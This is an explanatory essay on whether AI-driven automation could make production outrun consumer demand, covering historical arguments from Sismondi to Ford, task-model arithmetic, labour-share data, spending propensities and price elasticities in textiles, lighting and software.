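# AI, consumer purchasing power and jobs: how production could outrun demand

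## How products, revenue and jobs depend on one another

Artificial intelligence (AI) lets firms produce the same goods and services with fewer hours of human work. Earlier technologies did this too, and economists usually expect the people who lose their jobs to find others and the economy as a whole to grow richer. A less orthodox argument is that replacing workers can also reduce demand, because most households live on wages. If firms in every industry replace workers at about the same time, many of their customers lose income, and sales may then fall too low to support the remaining jobs. The effect on sales is greatest when people on low and middle incomes lose wages, because they spend nearly all they earn.

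A car maker uses the revenue from its cars to pay its staff, its suppliers, its lenders and, if anything remains, its owners. The staff spend their wages on rent, food and haircuts, and some of them buy cars. The steel company uses the car maker's payments to pay its own staff, who also spend their wages. A wage is therefore a cost to the firm that pays it and, a little later, revenue for other firms. John Ganz, who writes the newsletter Unpopular Front, describes a consequence that worried the British economist John Maynard Keynes: a single business gains when it cuts its wage bill, but if all businesses do so together, total consumer demand falls.

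A household's purchasing power is what its income can buy at current prices. It rises when pay goes up or prices fall, so cheaper products help people who still have an income much more than those who have lost theirs.

Firms earn revenue from more than workers' spending. Owners spend part of their profits, firms buy machines and buildings from one another, governments buy roads and medicines, and foreigners buy exports. Economists call total spending on an economy's output aggregate demand, which is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports (exports minus imports). A robot doesn't buy cars as a worker would, but its maker earns money from selling it, and its owner may spend the profits from using it. The main dispute is over how much such spending makes up for the lost wages.

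Aggregate demand also has to keep up with potential output, which is what the economy could produce if everyone who wants work had a job. AI raises potential output by letting each worker produce more. Actual output can fall short of potential, as it does in recessions, when factories run below capacity while people look for jobs.

### The arithmetic of output and hours

Productivity, as economists use the word, is output per hour worked. Output is therefore productivity multiplied by hours, and for small changes this gives a simple rule:

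growth in hours worked = growth in output − growth in productivity

The figures in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, follow this pattern. Between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, output in American business outside farming grew by 2.7 percent a year and productivity by 2.3 percent, so hours grew by 0.4 percent. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, output and productivity both rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, and hours did not change. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019, yet hours have fallen by 0.2 percent a year because output grew by only 0.1 percent. Rapid productivity growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of work, which depends on whether output grows more slowly than productivity.

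The rule holds by definition, so it cannot be used to identify causes. Output may grow slowly because customers have too little money or because firms cannot find staff or materials.

Suppose that a hundred workers make 10 units each, or 1,000 in all, and that AI raises this to 12.5 units each. If all hundred stay, they make 1,250 units, and the firm needs buyers for every one of them. Sales have to rise by 25 percent, exactly as much as productivity. If buyers take 1,050 units, the firm needs 1,050 ÷ 12.5 = 84 workers, and sixteen jobs go even though sales have grown. (With changes this large, subtraction is only a rough guide. It gives a fall of 20 percent, where the true figure is 1.05 ÷ 1.25 = 0.84, a fall of 16 percent.)

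The firm could instead keep all hundred workers and cut their week from 40 hours to 33.6. That saves the jobs, but at the same hourly pay the workers together lose as much income as they would through layoffs.

A single firm may well sell 1,250 units by taking customers from its rivals, which then cut jobs instead. The economy as a whole can't do this, so it needs households, firms or governments to buy 25 percent more, whether because prices have fallen or because someone's income has risen. Alternatively, the sixteen workers can move to other work, as farm labourers once moved into factories, and the economy then produces something new as well as the 1,050 units. But if they find no work, they spend less, and the firms that used to sell to them lose revenue. Sales may then fall below 1,050 units, and if they return to 1,000, only 80 workers keep their jobs.

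### Three predictions

People who make the argument predict different outcomes, and critics often refute one that the argument does not depend on. The strongest prediction is a *shrinking economy*, in which automation makes total output fall. A milder one is a *demand shortfall*, in which output grows but stays below potential and there is unemployment. The mildest is *growth without jobs*, in which output keeps up with its potential but employment or wages do not grow.

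A parable in the economist Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* illustrates how products, revenue and jobs depend on one another. A hundred workers and ten owners live on an island and consume fish and coconuts. When self-operating nets take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, and they may even gain because fish is now cheaper. Once a machine can pick the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts each a day, so the island sells 200 units a day, though its machines could produce 10,000.

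Imas does not state what the island produced before, but if every worker had eaten just one fish and one coconut a day, output was 400 units and has now halved. If the owners instead wanted 1,000 units between them, output would have more than doubled, but there would be a demand shortfall because most of the machines would stand idle, and the workers would be no better off. If the owners wanted enough banquets and boats to keep every machine busy, the shortfall would disappear, but the workers would still go hungry because the economy would have grown without creating jobs.

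Imas thinks a fall in output is unlikely because it requires several extreme conditions at once: machines must take over nearly all work, the rich must run out of things to want, their savings must fail to become investment, and governments must do nothing. Imas expects weak demand to slow AI-driven growth rather than reverse it. The parable supports this view, since the fall in output there depends entirely on how much ten people can eat.

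A demand shortfall and growth without jobs call for different remedies. In a demand shortfall, extra spending by anyone puts people back to work, as long as some tasks still need them. In growth without jobs, the economy already sells all it can make, so more spending would mostly raise prices. Workers would need new skills or some other way to get a share of the income. Rising output rules out a shrinking economy but not growth without jobs. In the third quarter of 2026, American output rose while hours worked stayed flat, which looks like growth without jobs. But that is only one quarter, and flat hours need not mean unemployment if few additional people want work.

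### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back to the Swiss economist Sismondi's *Political Economy* of 1815. He described the economy as a circle in which wealth produces revenue, revenue pays for consumption, consumption creates demand for labour, and labour adds to wealth. He thought that if one part grew faster than the others, the whole economy would fall into disorder and the poor would suffer.

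Sismondi's main example was the stocking frame, a knitting machine with which one worker did the work of a hundred. By his reckoning, 100,000 women knitting by hand made 10 million pairs a year, which sold for £2.5 million. A fifth of that paid for raw material, and the rest gave each knitter £20. With frames, 1,000 workers could make the same number. Prices fell by only a tenth, and he assumed that buyers would use the saving to wear slightly finer stockings. That kept 100 more people at work, and building and repairing the machines employed another 100. In all, 1,200 people had work, down from 100,000. He added that the job losses also reduced the number of customers, "for all the ruined workmen were consumers".

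Sismondi's calculation does not account for all the revenue. At the old pay, 1,200 workers cost £24,000, and raw material cost £500,000. Stockings still sold for £2.25 million, which leaves about £1.7 million for the manufacturers and whoever financed and built their machines. Sismondi answered that one rich manufacturer's luxuries encourage industry far less than "the honest plenty of a hundred households". He may have been right, but he did not show it, and the same question about owners' spending arises in later versions of the argument. His belief that the number of buyers could scarcely grow any further has not held up.

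Sismondi thought a labour-saving invention did no harm while it brought a product within reach of poorer people or while new countries were still opening their markets. He expected harm once the whole civilised world had become a single market. He developed this argument in *New Principles of Political Economy* (1819). In 1897, Lenin summed up the book's argument as the claim that production inevitably outruns consumption, because large-scale industry turns most people into day labourers and creates unemployment.

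In Britain, economists disputed whether a "general glut", an excess of all goods at once, was possible. In *Principles of Political Economy* (first published in 1820), Malthus argued that it was. He blamed saving, whereas Sismondi had stressed machines. Suppose farmers and manufacturers sell to each other, and both grow more productive. If the farmers give up lace and velvet in order to save, the manufacturers lose the sales that would have paid for the farmers' extra produce. Malthus argued that beyond a certain point, saving puts labourers out of work because too few people are both able and willing to buy. This contradicted Say's law, the doctrine that production creates its own demand. Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, filled a manuscript with objections. *Editor’s Intro to Ricardo’s Notes on Malthus* (Sraffa and Dobb, 2005) quotes a letter in which he calls the chapter on excessive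 accumulation of capital perhaps the most objectionable.

According to HET Website's *The General Glut Controversy*, Malthus and Ricardo were arguing about different claims. Malthus argued that a glut, or what would now be called a demand shortfall, could happen, and he remarked that a natural tendency to recover does not prove that nobody was ill. Ricardo denied that a glut could be permanent, because falling profits and prices would correct it in the long run.

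Automation returned to the centre of the argument with *The Lights in the Tunnel* (Ford 2009), which describes the world's mass market as a dark tunnel full of moving lights. Each light is a consumer, and the more purchasing power the person has, the brighter the light. Firms advertise on panels along the walls. When someone buys a car, their light dims a little, while the car maker's panel and its employees' lights brighten. Ford then supposes that machines take perhaps 40 or 50 percent of ordinary jobs and that the people who held them find no others. Profits rise at first, and the owners' lights brighten. But as more workers' lights go out, sales fall. Firms cannot return the machines they have bought, so they cut more staff, and eventually the owners' lights fade too.

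Ford argues that rich buyers cannot make up the loss, because a seller of $50 phones would rather have a thousand ordinary customers than two billionaires. But this shows only that phone makers need many customers, since the billionaires may buy other things. Ford also compares the tunnel with the slave states of the American South, where a few planters held most of the wealth. He attributes that economy's survival for more than two hundred years to cotton exports, but the world as a whole has nobody to export to. Sismondi had made the same point about a single world market.

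The economist Robin Hanson replied on the blog Overcoming Bias that inequality might be unjust or politically dangerous but did not threaten collapse, since "producers can focus on giving the rich what they want". Ford (2009) answered with a scenario in which unemployment passes 15 and then 20 percent, homeowners stop paying their mortgages, and consumption and investment plunge. Hanson agreed that a sudden change would be disruptive but denied that disruption implied falling production. Ford then pointed to a graph comparing actual and potential output during the recession then under way.

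Hanson and Ford disagreed less than they supposed. Hanson took seriously the prospect of machines that do almost all jobs and earn almost all income, and criticized other economists for ignoring it, so he accepted that the economy could grow without jobs. Ford's graph was good evidence that a demand shortfall can happen. Neither man settled whether automation would make the economy shrink permanently.

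Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), starting from the concern that people supply online companies with valuable data and writing for nothing. Dice (2013), a careers site for technology workers, quoted his complaint that "Great fortunes are being made on shrinking the economy instead of growing it." *Share the Digital Wealth*, by Dyson and Lanier, reprints the passage in which he warns that capitalism and democracy will "gradually grind to a halt" if people continue to go unpaid for what they contribute. Part of what he describes is a matter of accounting, because value that people create without payment still exists but drops out of measured output, though the loss of income is real.

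The argument came back in early 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a fictional memo from June 2028, by the firm Citrini Research, had gripped Wall Street. In March, *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presented a formal model of the argument, in which each round of layoffs erodes the purchasing power that all firms rely on. The paper describes the limiting case as "boundless productivity and zero demand", but output does not fall in its basic model, because every firm produces the same quantity however many workers it replaces. The lost spending instead lowers prices, revenue and eventually profits.

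## How automation moves income from people who spend it to people who save it

When a firm replaces a worker with software, total spending falls only if the money it saves on wages goes to people who spend less of it than the worker did. In the argument that automation reduces demand, these people are the firm's owners.

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive in pay and benefits. The rest goes mainly to owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and firms.

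### Machines and tasks

Most recent research on automation uses the task model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. It treats production as a list of tasks. A bank, for instance, checks loan applications, answers calls and repairs cash machines. Machines can do some tasks, only people can do the others, and better AI adds to those machines can do. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) use a simple version of the model to work out how automation affects consumer demand.

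In their version, firms spend the same amount on every task, because when one becomes cheaper they use proportionately more of it. If machines do 40 percent of the tasks, the owners of the machines receive 40 percent of national income and workers receive 60 percent. When AI lets machines take over a further 3 percent of all tasks, the labour share falls to 57 percent. In symbols:

labour share = 1 − J

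output = (aK ÷ J)^J × (bL ÷ (1 − J))^(1 − J)

Here J is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the stock of machines and L is the amount of labour. The letters a and b stand for what one unit of capital and one unit of labour produce at a single task. Firms spread their machines over the automated tasks and their workers over the others. Automation raises output because machines do some tasks more cheaply, which frees workers to do more of the rest.

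The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so automation pushes it in both directions. Machines displace workers from some tasks, which lowers the wage, but they also cut costs and expand output, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks (Yango, 2026, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*).

Suppose machines do the newly automated tasks at half the cost of workers. By the formula, moving 3 percent of all tasks to machines raises output per worker by about 2 percent (0.03 × ln 2). Workers now receive 57 percent of that output instead of 60, so the average wage falls by about 3 percent. The wage would rise only if workers had cost more than about five and a half times as much as machines in those tasks. This calculation holds the stock of machines fixed. Firms that automate usually buy more machines, which makes output and wages higher than calculated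 here.

### From income to spending

The marginal propensity to consume is the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Suppose that workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20, and that 3 percent of national income moves from workers to owners. Workers then cut their spending by 2.7 percent of national income and owners raise theirs by 0.6 percent. Consumption falls by 2.1 percent of national income:

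fall in consumption = income moved × (workers' propensity − owners' propensity)

That is the effect before anyone reacts. Firms may then cut more jobs as sales fall, but the owners' savings may pay for new factories, and the central bank may lower interest rates.

Fornaro and Wolf assume more starkly that workers spend everything they earn. Owners in their model value wealth for its own sake and save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. If policy does not respond, automation can cause a slump in which workers receive a smaller share of a smaller output, and firms that expect weak sales invest less. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict this outcome. When the central bank in their model keeps everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before.

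### Measured propensities

The 90 and 20 cents are illustrations, and measured differences between households are smaller. In *Fiscal Policy and MPC Heterogeneity* (2014), Tullio Jappelli and Luigi Pistaferri used a survey that asked Italian households to imagine an unexpected payment worth a month's income. On average, households said they would spend 48 percent of it, and those with little cash and savings said they would spend much more than affluent ones. But the survey asked about an imaginary, one-time payment, and a family that loses a wage for good has to cut its spending by more than a family that misses one payment.

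Income over many years is a better guide to permanent losses. In *Do the Rich Save More?* (2004), Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes used three American household surveys to compare people by lifetime income, since someone who has one good year tends to save much of it. People with high lifetime incomes saved a much larger share of what they earned. They also saved more of each extra dollar, but this difference was weaker. The formula uses the share of each extra dollar that people spend, so a gap of 70 cents is probably too wide. If workers spent 70 cents and owners 40, the shift of 3 percent would reduce consumption by 0.9 percent of national income.

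Owners also spend more when their shares rise in value, even if they receive no extra cash. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* gives the standard estimate, about 2 cents of extra spending a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. For housing wealth the figure is two or three times as high. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), compared American counties where people own many shares with counties where they own few, and estimated 3.2 cents for share wealth.

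An extra dollar of lasting annual profit raises the value of shares by far more than a dollar. The Economic Policy Institute puts American shares at about 40 times annual earnings, so that dollar adds $40 to owners' wealth. At two cents per dollar of wealth, owners then spend 80 cents more each year. The table applies the same reasoning to lower share prices, with workers still spending 90 cents of each dollar and 3 percent of national income moving to owners.

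| Share price per dollar of annual profit | Owners' extra spending per dollar of profit | Fall in consumption, as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 cents | 2.1% |
| $20 | 40 cents | 1.5% |
| $30 | 60 cents | 0.9% |
| $40 | 80 cents | 0.3% |

So the assumption that owners spend only 20 cents fits a stock market priced at 10 times earnings, a quarter of the recent level. The bottom row is still a best case, because it requires investors to believe that the extra profits will last, and because some of the profits go to foreigners or to firms without traded shares. If investors foresaw the profits, share prices rose in advance and owners have already increased their spending, so they add no new spending to offset the loss when workers' pay falls.

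High share prices can also fall. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that a drop from 40 to 30 times earnings would wipe out about $10 trillion of household wealth and reduce consumption by around $200 billion a year, or 0.65 percent of GDP. It doubts that this alone would push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

### The American labour share

The labour share in American business outside farming was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The highest figure charted in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) is 66.2 percent, from late 1960. The share was still 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Most of the decline since 2000 came before firms had today's AI, and GDN Online attributes the long fall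 to forces including weaker trade unions and globalisation.

The latest fall was faster. A year earlier the share was 53.8 percent, on the first estimate that Fortune (2026) reported, so it fell by about one percentage point in four quarters. It fell because output per hour rose by 2.4 percent over the year while hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau. The Bureau also reports that at corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8 percent.

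A broader measure, which covers the whole economy including government, gives a similar result. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on course to make up less than half of US gross domestic income this year, for the only time since 1929. This measure leaves out self-employed people's earnings from work, part of which the Bureau counts as labour income, so the two percentages are not comparable.

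This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the change. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the profit share of corporate income rose by about five percentage points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, and workers regained two of those points during 2024 and 2025, while firms were adopting AI. The reversal in 2026 is consistent with a delayed effect of AI, but one year of strong profits has many possible causes.

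Trelysa Long of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that the income workers lose does not necessarily go to shareholders. In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026) reports that wages and salaries grew by 68 percent between early 2015 and early 2026. Taxes on production and imports grew by 87 percent and rental income by 92 percent, but dividends and interest grew by only 52 percent. Corporate profits after tax grew by 113 percent, mainly because the profits that firms kept grew by 168 percent.

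Long is right that the money did not all go to shareholders as cash. But some of these categories do little to support consumer demand. Much of the rental income is an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, which is not money they can spend. Profits that a firm retains are not spent on consumption, but they support demand if the firm invests them, or if they raise share prices and shareholders spend more. Taxes do support demand, because governments spend them.

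Since 2000, the labour share has fallen by 11 percentage points without the drop in consumption that this argument implies. If workers spend 70 cents more of each extra dollar than owners do, consumption should have fallen by nearly 8 percent of output. But American households still consume about two-thirds of GDP or slightly more, as they did then, because government benefits, borrowing, and gains on houses and shares made up the difference. It is unclear whether these could do so again if AI shifted income faster.

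### Rich households and the stock market

The richest tenth of Americans now account for almost half of consumption, a record since 1989 (Κουσάκη, 2026, *Η οικονομία του 10%*). In 2025, the research firm Moody's Analytics estimated the share at about 49 percent. Moody's puts the share of the richest fifth at 59 percent (Saaka, 2026, *The Top 20% Are Carrying the U.S. Economy. Here's the Split*). An average household in that fifth would then spend nearly six times as much as an average household in the other four-fifths.

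Critics doubt these numbers because Moody's estimates spending indirectly. It starts from Federal Reserve data on what households earn, own and owe, estimates how much each group saved, and counts the rest of the group's income as spending, so any error in estimated saving becomes an error in spending. In the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, where households report what they bought, the top fifth accounts for just under two-fifths of spending. The survey probably understates that share, since rich households are hard to recruit and tend to underreport their spending. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

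The Moody's estimate is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the rich save most of their money. Official estimates put the top tenth's share of after-tax income well below half. If this group accounted for nearly half of spending, it would be spending a larger part of its income than everyone else, which it could do only by spending gains on shares and houses. In that case, moving income to the rich would reduce consumption less than the simple arithmetic implies, but consumption would depend heavily on asset prices.

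Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, warns that "it is critical to consider the durability of the runup in stock prices" (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). Saaka also cites the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which finds that older and richer households do most of the spending that comes from rising wealth, especially on travel, leisure and new vehicles. A fall in share prices would therefore hurt workers in those industries even if they own no shares.

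The evidence on the growth of spending in 2026 is mixed. Saaka describes lower- and middle-income households cutting back on non-essentials. Liebergen (2026), in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*, reported in August that the gap between rich and poor seemed to be shrinking, though economists warned that people might be relying on credit. If so, they will have less to spend later, because they must eventually repay the debt out of the same wages.

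### Wages that rise while the labour share falls

Wages can rise while workers' share of output falls, if output grows enough. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor, an economist at MIT, and B.N. Kausik argue that this is the normal case. They prove that in a competitive economy where doubling both machines and hours of work doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, automation raises the average wage even as it lowers workers' share of output.

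They then fitted their formula to data from the United States and eleven other rich countries and concluded that the labour share was too high in all twelve. They estimate that a 1 percent fall in the US labour share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share accounts for about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

These estimates are less secure than the principle. The main term in the formula is one minus the labour share times the logarithm of capital per hour, with capital in dollars. If Autor and Kausik had measured capital in thousands of dollars, that term would change sign, and the same fall in the labour share would seem to lower wages. Because the result depends on the unit of measurement, it cannot establish how much workers gain. In the task model, the gain depends instead on how much cheaper machines are at the tasks they take over.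 Autor and Kausik also limit their claim to declines in the labour share that come from innovation or investment. If firms take a larger share because they face less competition, wages fall with no gain in output to make up for it.

Demand can fall behind output even when wages rise. Suppose that output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20, households consume 62. Automation then raises potential output to 110 and cuts the labour share to 57 percent. If the economy produces all 110, workers' income rises to 62.7 and total consumption to about 66. Output has then grown by 10 but consumption by only about 4, so demand falls short unless firms, governments or foreigners buy the other 6.

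In 2026, American output is growing faster than workers' purchasing power. Over the year to the third quarter, hours worked rose by 0.2 percent and real hourly pay by 0.7 percent, giving workers about 0.9 percent more purchasing power, while output rose by 2.6 percent. Workers can buy more than they could a year ago, but a growing share of output must be sold to other buyers.

### Who loses income first

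Much of what AI does well, such as writing, programming and analysis, is the work of well-paid office staff, so it may affect them before the low-paid workers with whom the argument usually starts. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, suggests that AI could make workers more productive and that those on low and middle incomes might benefit most.

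By November Barr was more cautious. He said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but that AI seemed to be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). The field studies that Yango cites find that generative AI raises the productivity of inexperienced workers the most. The two findings are compatible, since a firm whose beginners work faster may hire fewer of them. The Economic Policy Institute found that the job market for young graduates had cooled along with everyone else's, and it considers the evidence on AI unsettled.

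If well-paid workers lose their income first, spending initially falls less for each dollar lost. Suppose they spend 60 cents of each dollar instead of 90, while owners still spend 20. Moving 3 percent of national income from these workers to owners then cuts consumption by 1.2 percent of national income instead of 2.1 percent. Moving that much income also takes fewer layoffs, because each salary is larger. Young graduates are an exception, since they have had little time to save and may have to cut their spending almost at once.

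People on low incomes would still be affected, but later. Office workers pay for restaurant meals, childcare, cleaning and building work, and when they cut back, the people who provide these services lose hours. Some displaced office workers would also apply for lower-paid jobs, competing with workers whom AI had not directly affected.

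## Whether lower prices bring back enough sales to keep jobs

Automation takes wages from some households, but it also makes goods and services cheaper to produce. If firms lower their prices, people who still have an income can buy more, and firms need staff to supply the extra sales. The Citrini memo described a scenario in which layoffs lead to more layoffs with "no natural brake". In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replied that prices are the brake. Albrecht accepts that panics and downward spirals happen, but regards them as exceptions that need a specific explanation. How much lower prices limit job losses depends on how far prices fall and how much more people then buy.

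### The condition for one industry

In an industry whose only cost is wages, if an hour of work costs $30 and yields 10 units, each unit costs $3. When productivity rises by half, to 15 units an hour, the unit cost falls by a third, to $2. If competition is strong, the price also falls by a third.

The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in quantity sold when the price falls by one percent. If e stays constant and firms pass on the whole saving, sales grow in proportion to A^e, where A is productivity. The number of jobs is sales divided by output per worker, so

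jobs change in proportion to A^e ÷ A = A^(e − 1)

Jobs grow if e is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The table shows what happens when productivity rises by 50 percent.

| Elasticity | Sales | Revenue | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% | +22% |

If an industry spends all its revenue on wages and the wage stays the same, jobs change by the same percentage as revenue. The industry therefore keeps its workers if buyers spend as much on its product as before.

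Firms may keep part of the saving when their costs fall. Pass-through, r, is the percentage by which price falls when cost falls by one percent. If e is the price elasticity of demand, jobs are proportional to productivity raised to the power re − 1, so they grow with productivity only if e is greater than 1 ÷ r. With a pass-through of one half, e must be above 2. If e is 1.5, a 50 percent productivity gain then cuts jobs by 10 percent, whereas it would add 22 percent if firms passed on the whole saving. Weak competition can therefore lead to job losses by letting firms keep more of the saving.

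Costs other than wages also weaken the effect. Suppose wages make up 40 percent of an industry's costs and nothing else gets cheaper. The 50 percent gain in productivity then lowers total cost by only 13 percent. Even if firms pass on the full saving and e is 1.5, sales rise by 24 percent and jobs fall by 17 percent. Some of the lost jobs reappear at the industry's suppliers, which deliver 24 percent more materials.

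These figures assume that buyers' incomes stay the same. If incomes fall by 10 percent and sales fall in proportion (an income elasticity of 1), sales and jobs end up 10 percent lower than they would otherwise be. With full pass-through and no other costs, the 18 percent loss of jobs becomes about 27 percent, and the 22 percent gain shrinks to about 10 percent. The price elasticity needed to preserve jobs rises from 1 to about 1.26. Lower prices can therefore outweigh a moderate loss of income if buyers respond strongly to them.

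### Textiles, steel and cars

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen argues that how much sales grow when prices fall explains why American manufacturers hired more people for decades while they automated, and later needed fewer. During the nineteenth century, productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers making cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, and the number in steelmaking fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

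Bessen's estimates of the price elasticity fall from well above 1 to almost nothing:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen wrote in VoxEU's *Automation and jobs* that the average adult in the early 1800s had one set of clothing, and that cheaper cloth let people buy more. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts added few sales.

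Bessen's model produces this pattern without any change in tastes. Buyers have many uses for cloth and buy it for every use that is worth more to them than the price. Suppose there are a hundred uses, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. At a price of $80, people buy cloth for 20 of them. A 10 percent price cut, to $72, adds eight more, so sales rise by 40 percent. At $20 they buy cloth for 80 uses, and a 10 percent cut adds only two, or 2.5 percent. Total spending is $1,600 at a price of $80, peaks at $2,500 at $50, and falls back to $1,600 at $20. If wages are the only cost and stay the same, jobs rise and fall with total spending. Bessen proved that demand is also elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones under several other common distributions of these values.

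The model tracks employment in the three industries closely, but long, smooth trends are easy to fit, and Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. Employment dropped noticeably in the Great Depression, when many customers had lost their incomes. It also fell below the model's estimates when globalisation hit steel after 1982 and textiles after 1995.

Bessen's conclusions about AI cover only the next ten or twenty years. Extra sales create jobs only while people do part of the work, and until recently they nearly always did. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had largely disappeared by 2010 because of automation. But AI can now complete much longer tasks than it could in 2019. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, told Yascha Mounk about a study of 46,000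 European Parliament speeches that had taken six months. Garicano used the coding tool Claude Code to repeat it for another topic in six to ten hours. The comparison overstates how much time AI saves, because Claude Code had the original programs to copy.

While demand is elastic, faster progress creates jobs faster, but it also saturates the market sooner. In the example of the hundred uses, a fourfold rise in productivity is enough to cut the price from $80 to $20. People took more than a century to go from owning one set of cotton clothes to full closets, and demand for some office services could saturate much faster.

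### Artificial light

Garicano uses artificial light to argue that demand becomes saturated. New Savanna's *AI and economic growth* (2025) reprints the remark that people use perhaps 100 times more light than in 1800, not 40,000 times more, because "Human demand has limits." Garicano's principle is sound, since an industry keeps its share of the economy only if the quantity sold grows about as fast as the price falls.

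The numbers are far off, at least for Britain. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimated that between 1800 and 2000 the price of light fell more than 3,000-fold after inflation. Total use rose 40,000-fold, and use per person about 12,000-fold. They measured light in lumen-hours; a wax candle gives off about 13 lumens. Multiplying their prices by their quantities shows how much the average person spent, in pounds of the year 2000:

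| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Use per person (lumen-hours) | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100,000 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

Spending on light per person rose sevenfold in the nineteenth century, then halved in the twentieth while incomes grew fivefold. Demand for light was eventually satisfied, but only after people had spent a growing share of their income on it for a long time. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that Victorians wanted so much light because it let them work, study and socialise at night.

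Fouquet and Pearson estimated that the price elasticity of demand for lighting in Britain was about 1.2 until the mid-nineteenth century, 1.7 in the 1860s and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the twentieth century. They warn that their statistical method may have distorted these figures, but the fall in spending after 1900 is visible without it. Scientific American's *Lower Cost Lighting May Not Lower Cost* describes a competing study, which found that people have spent a steady 0.7 percent of GDP on light for 300 years. A constant share would mean that use always grew enough to offset the fall in price, so demand never became saturated. Fouquet and Pearson doubt that demand responded in the same way through three centuries, and their British figures do not fit a constant share.

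### Software and other work that AI has made cheaper

If demand for software is still elastic, as demand for cloth was in 1810, cheaper programming should increase the work for programmers. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, written for the trading firm Citadel Securities, Frank Flight (2026) argues that this is happening, because engineers who get more done with AI are worth hiring for firms that previously could not afford the software they produce. From May 2025, when they began to rise, to the end of April 2026, advertisements for software developers on the American job site Indeed increased by 18 percent, while advertisements for all jobs fell by 4 percent. Advertisements for accountants also rose by 18 percent, and those in customer service and in banking and finance by 9 percent. Legal advertisements fell by 4 percent.

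These increases started from a low point. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, an index set to 100 in February 2020, was at 66 in February 2025 and 72 on 1 May 2026. It would have to rise another 39 percent to return to 100. In June 2026, developer postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, according to Indeed's research arm, the Hiring Lab, while postings for all jobs were about at theirs. Laura Ullrich, the lab's director of economic research, attributed the slump in technology hiring partly to overstaffing after the pandemic (CIO Dive, late 2025). The rebound may therefore be partly due to companies having finished correcting that overstaffing.

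Firms also want a different kind of developer. More than 47 percent of developer advertisements mentioned AI in April, according to Indeed figures reported by Fortune (2026). Some object that firms are hiring engineers to install systems that will later replace other staff. Flight responds by pointing to the increases in accountancy, customer service and finance, but a year of advertisements cannot show what will happen once the systems are in place. Advertisements also count vacancies rather than people at work. They are good evidence against the prediction that demand for programmers would collapse once AI could write code, but they do not measure how much demand for software rises when its price falls.

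Flight also analysed what managers of large American companies told investors. About 43 percent of firms presented AI as a complement to their workers, 51 percent were neutral and 5 percent presented it as a substitute. Managers have reasons not to announce that they will replace staff, so the 5 percent figure probably understates how many plan to.

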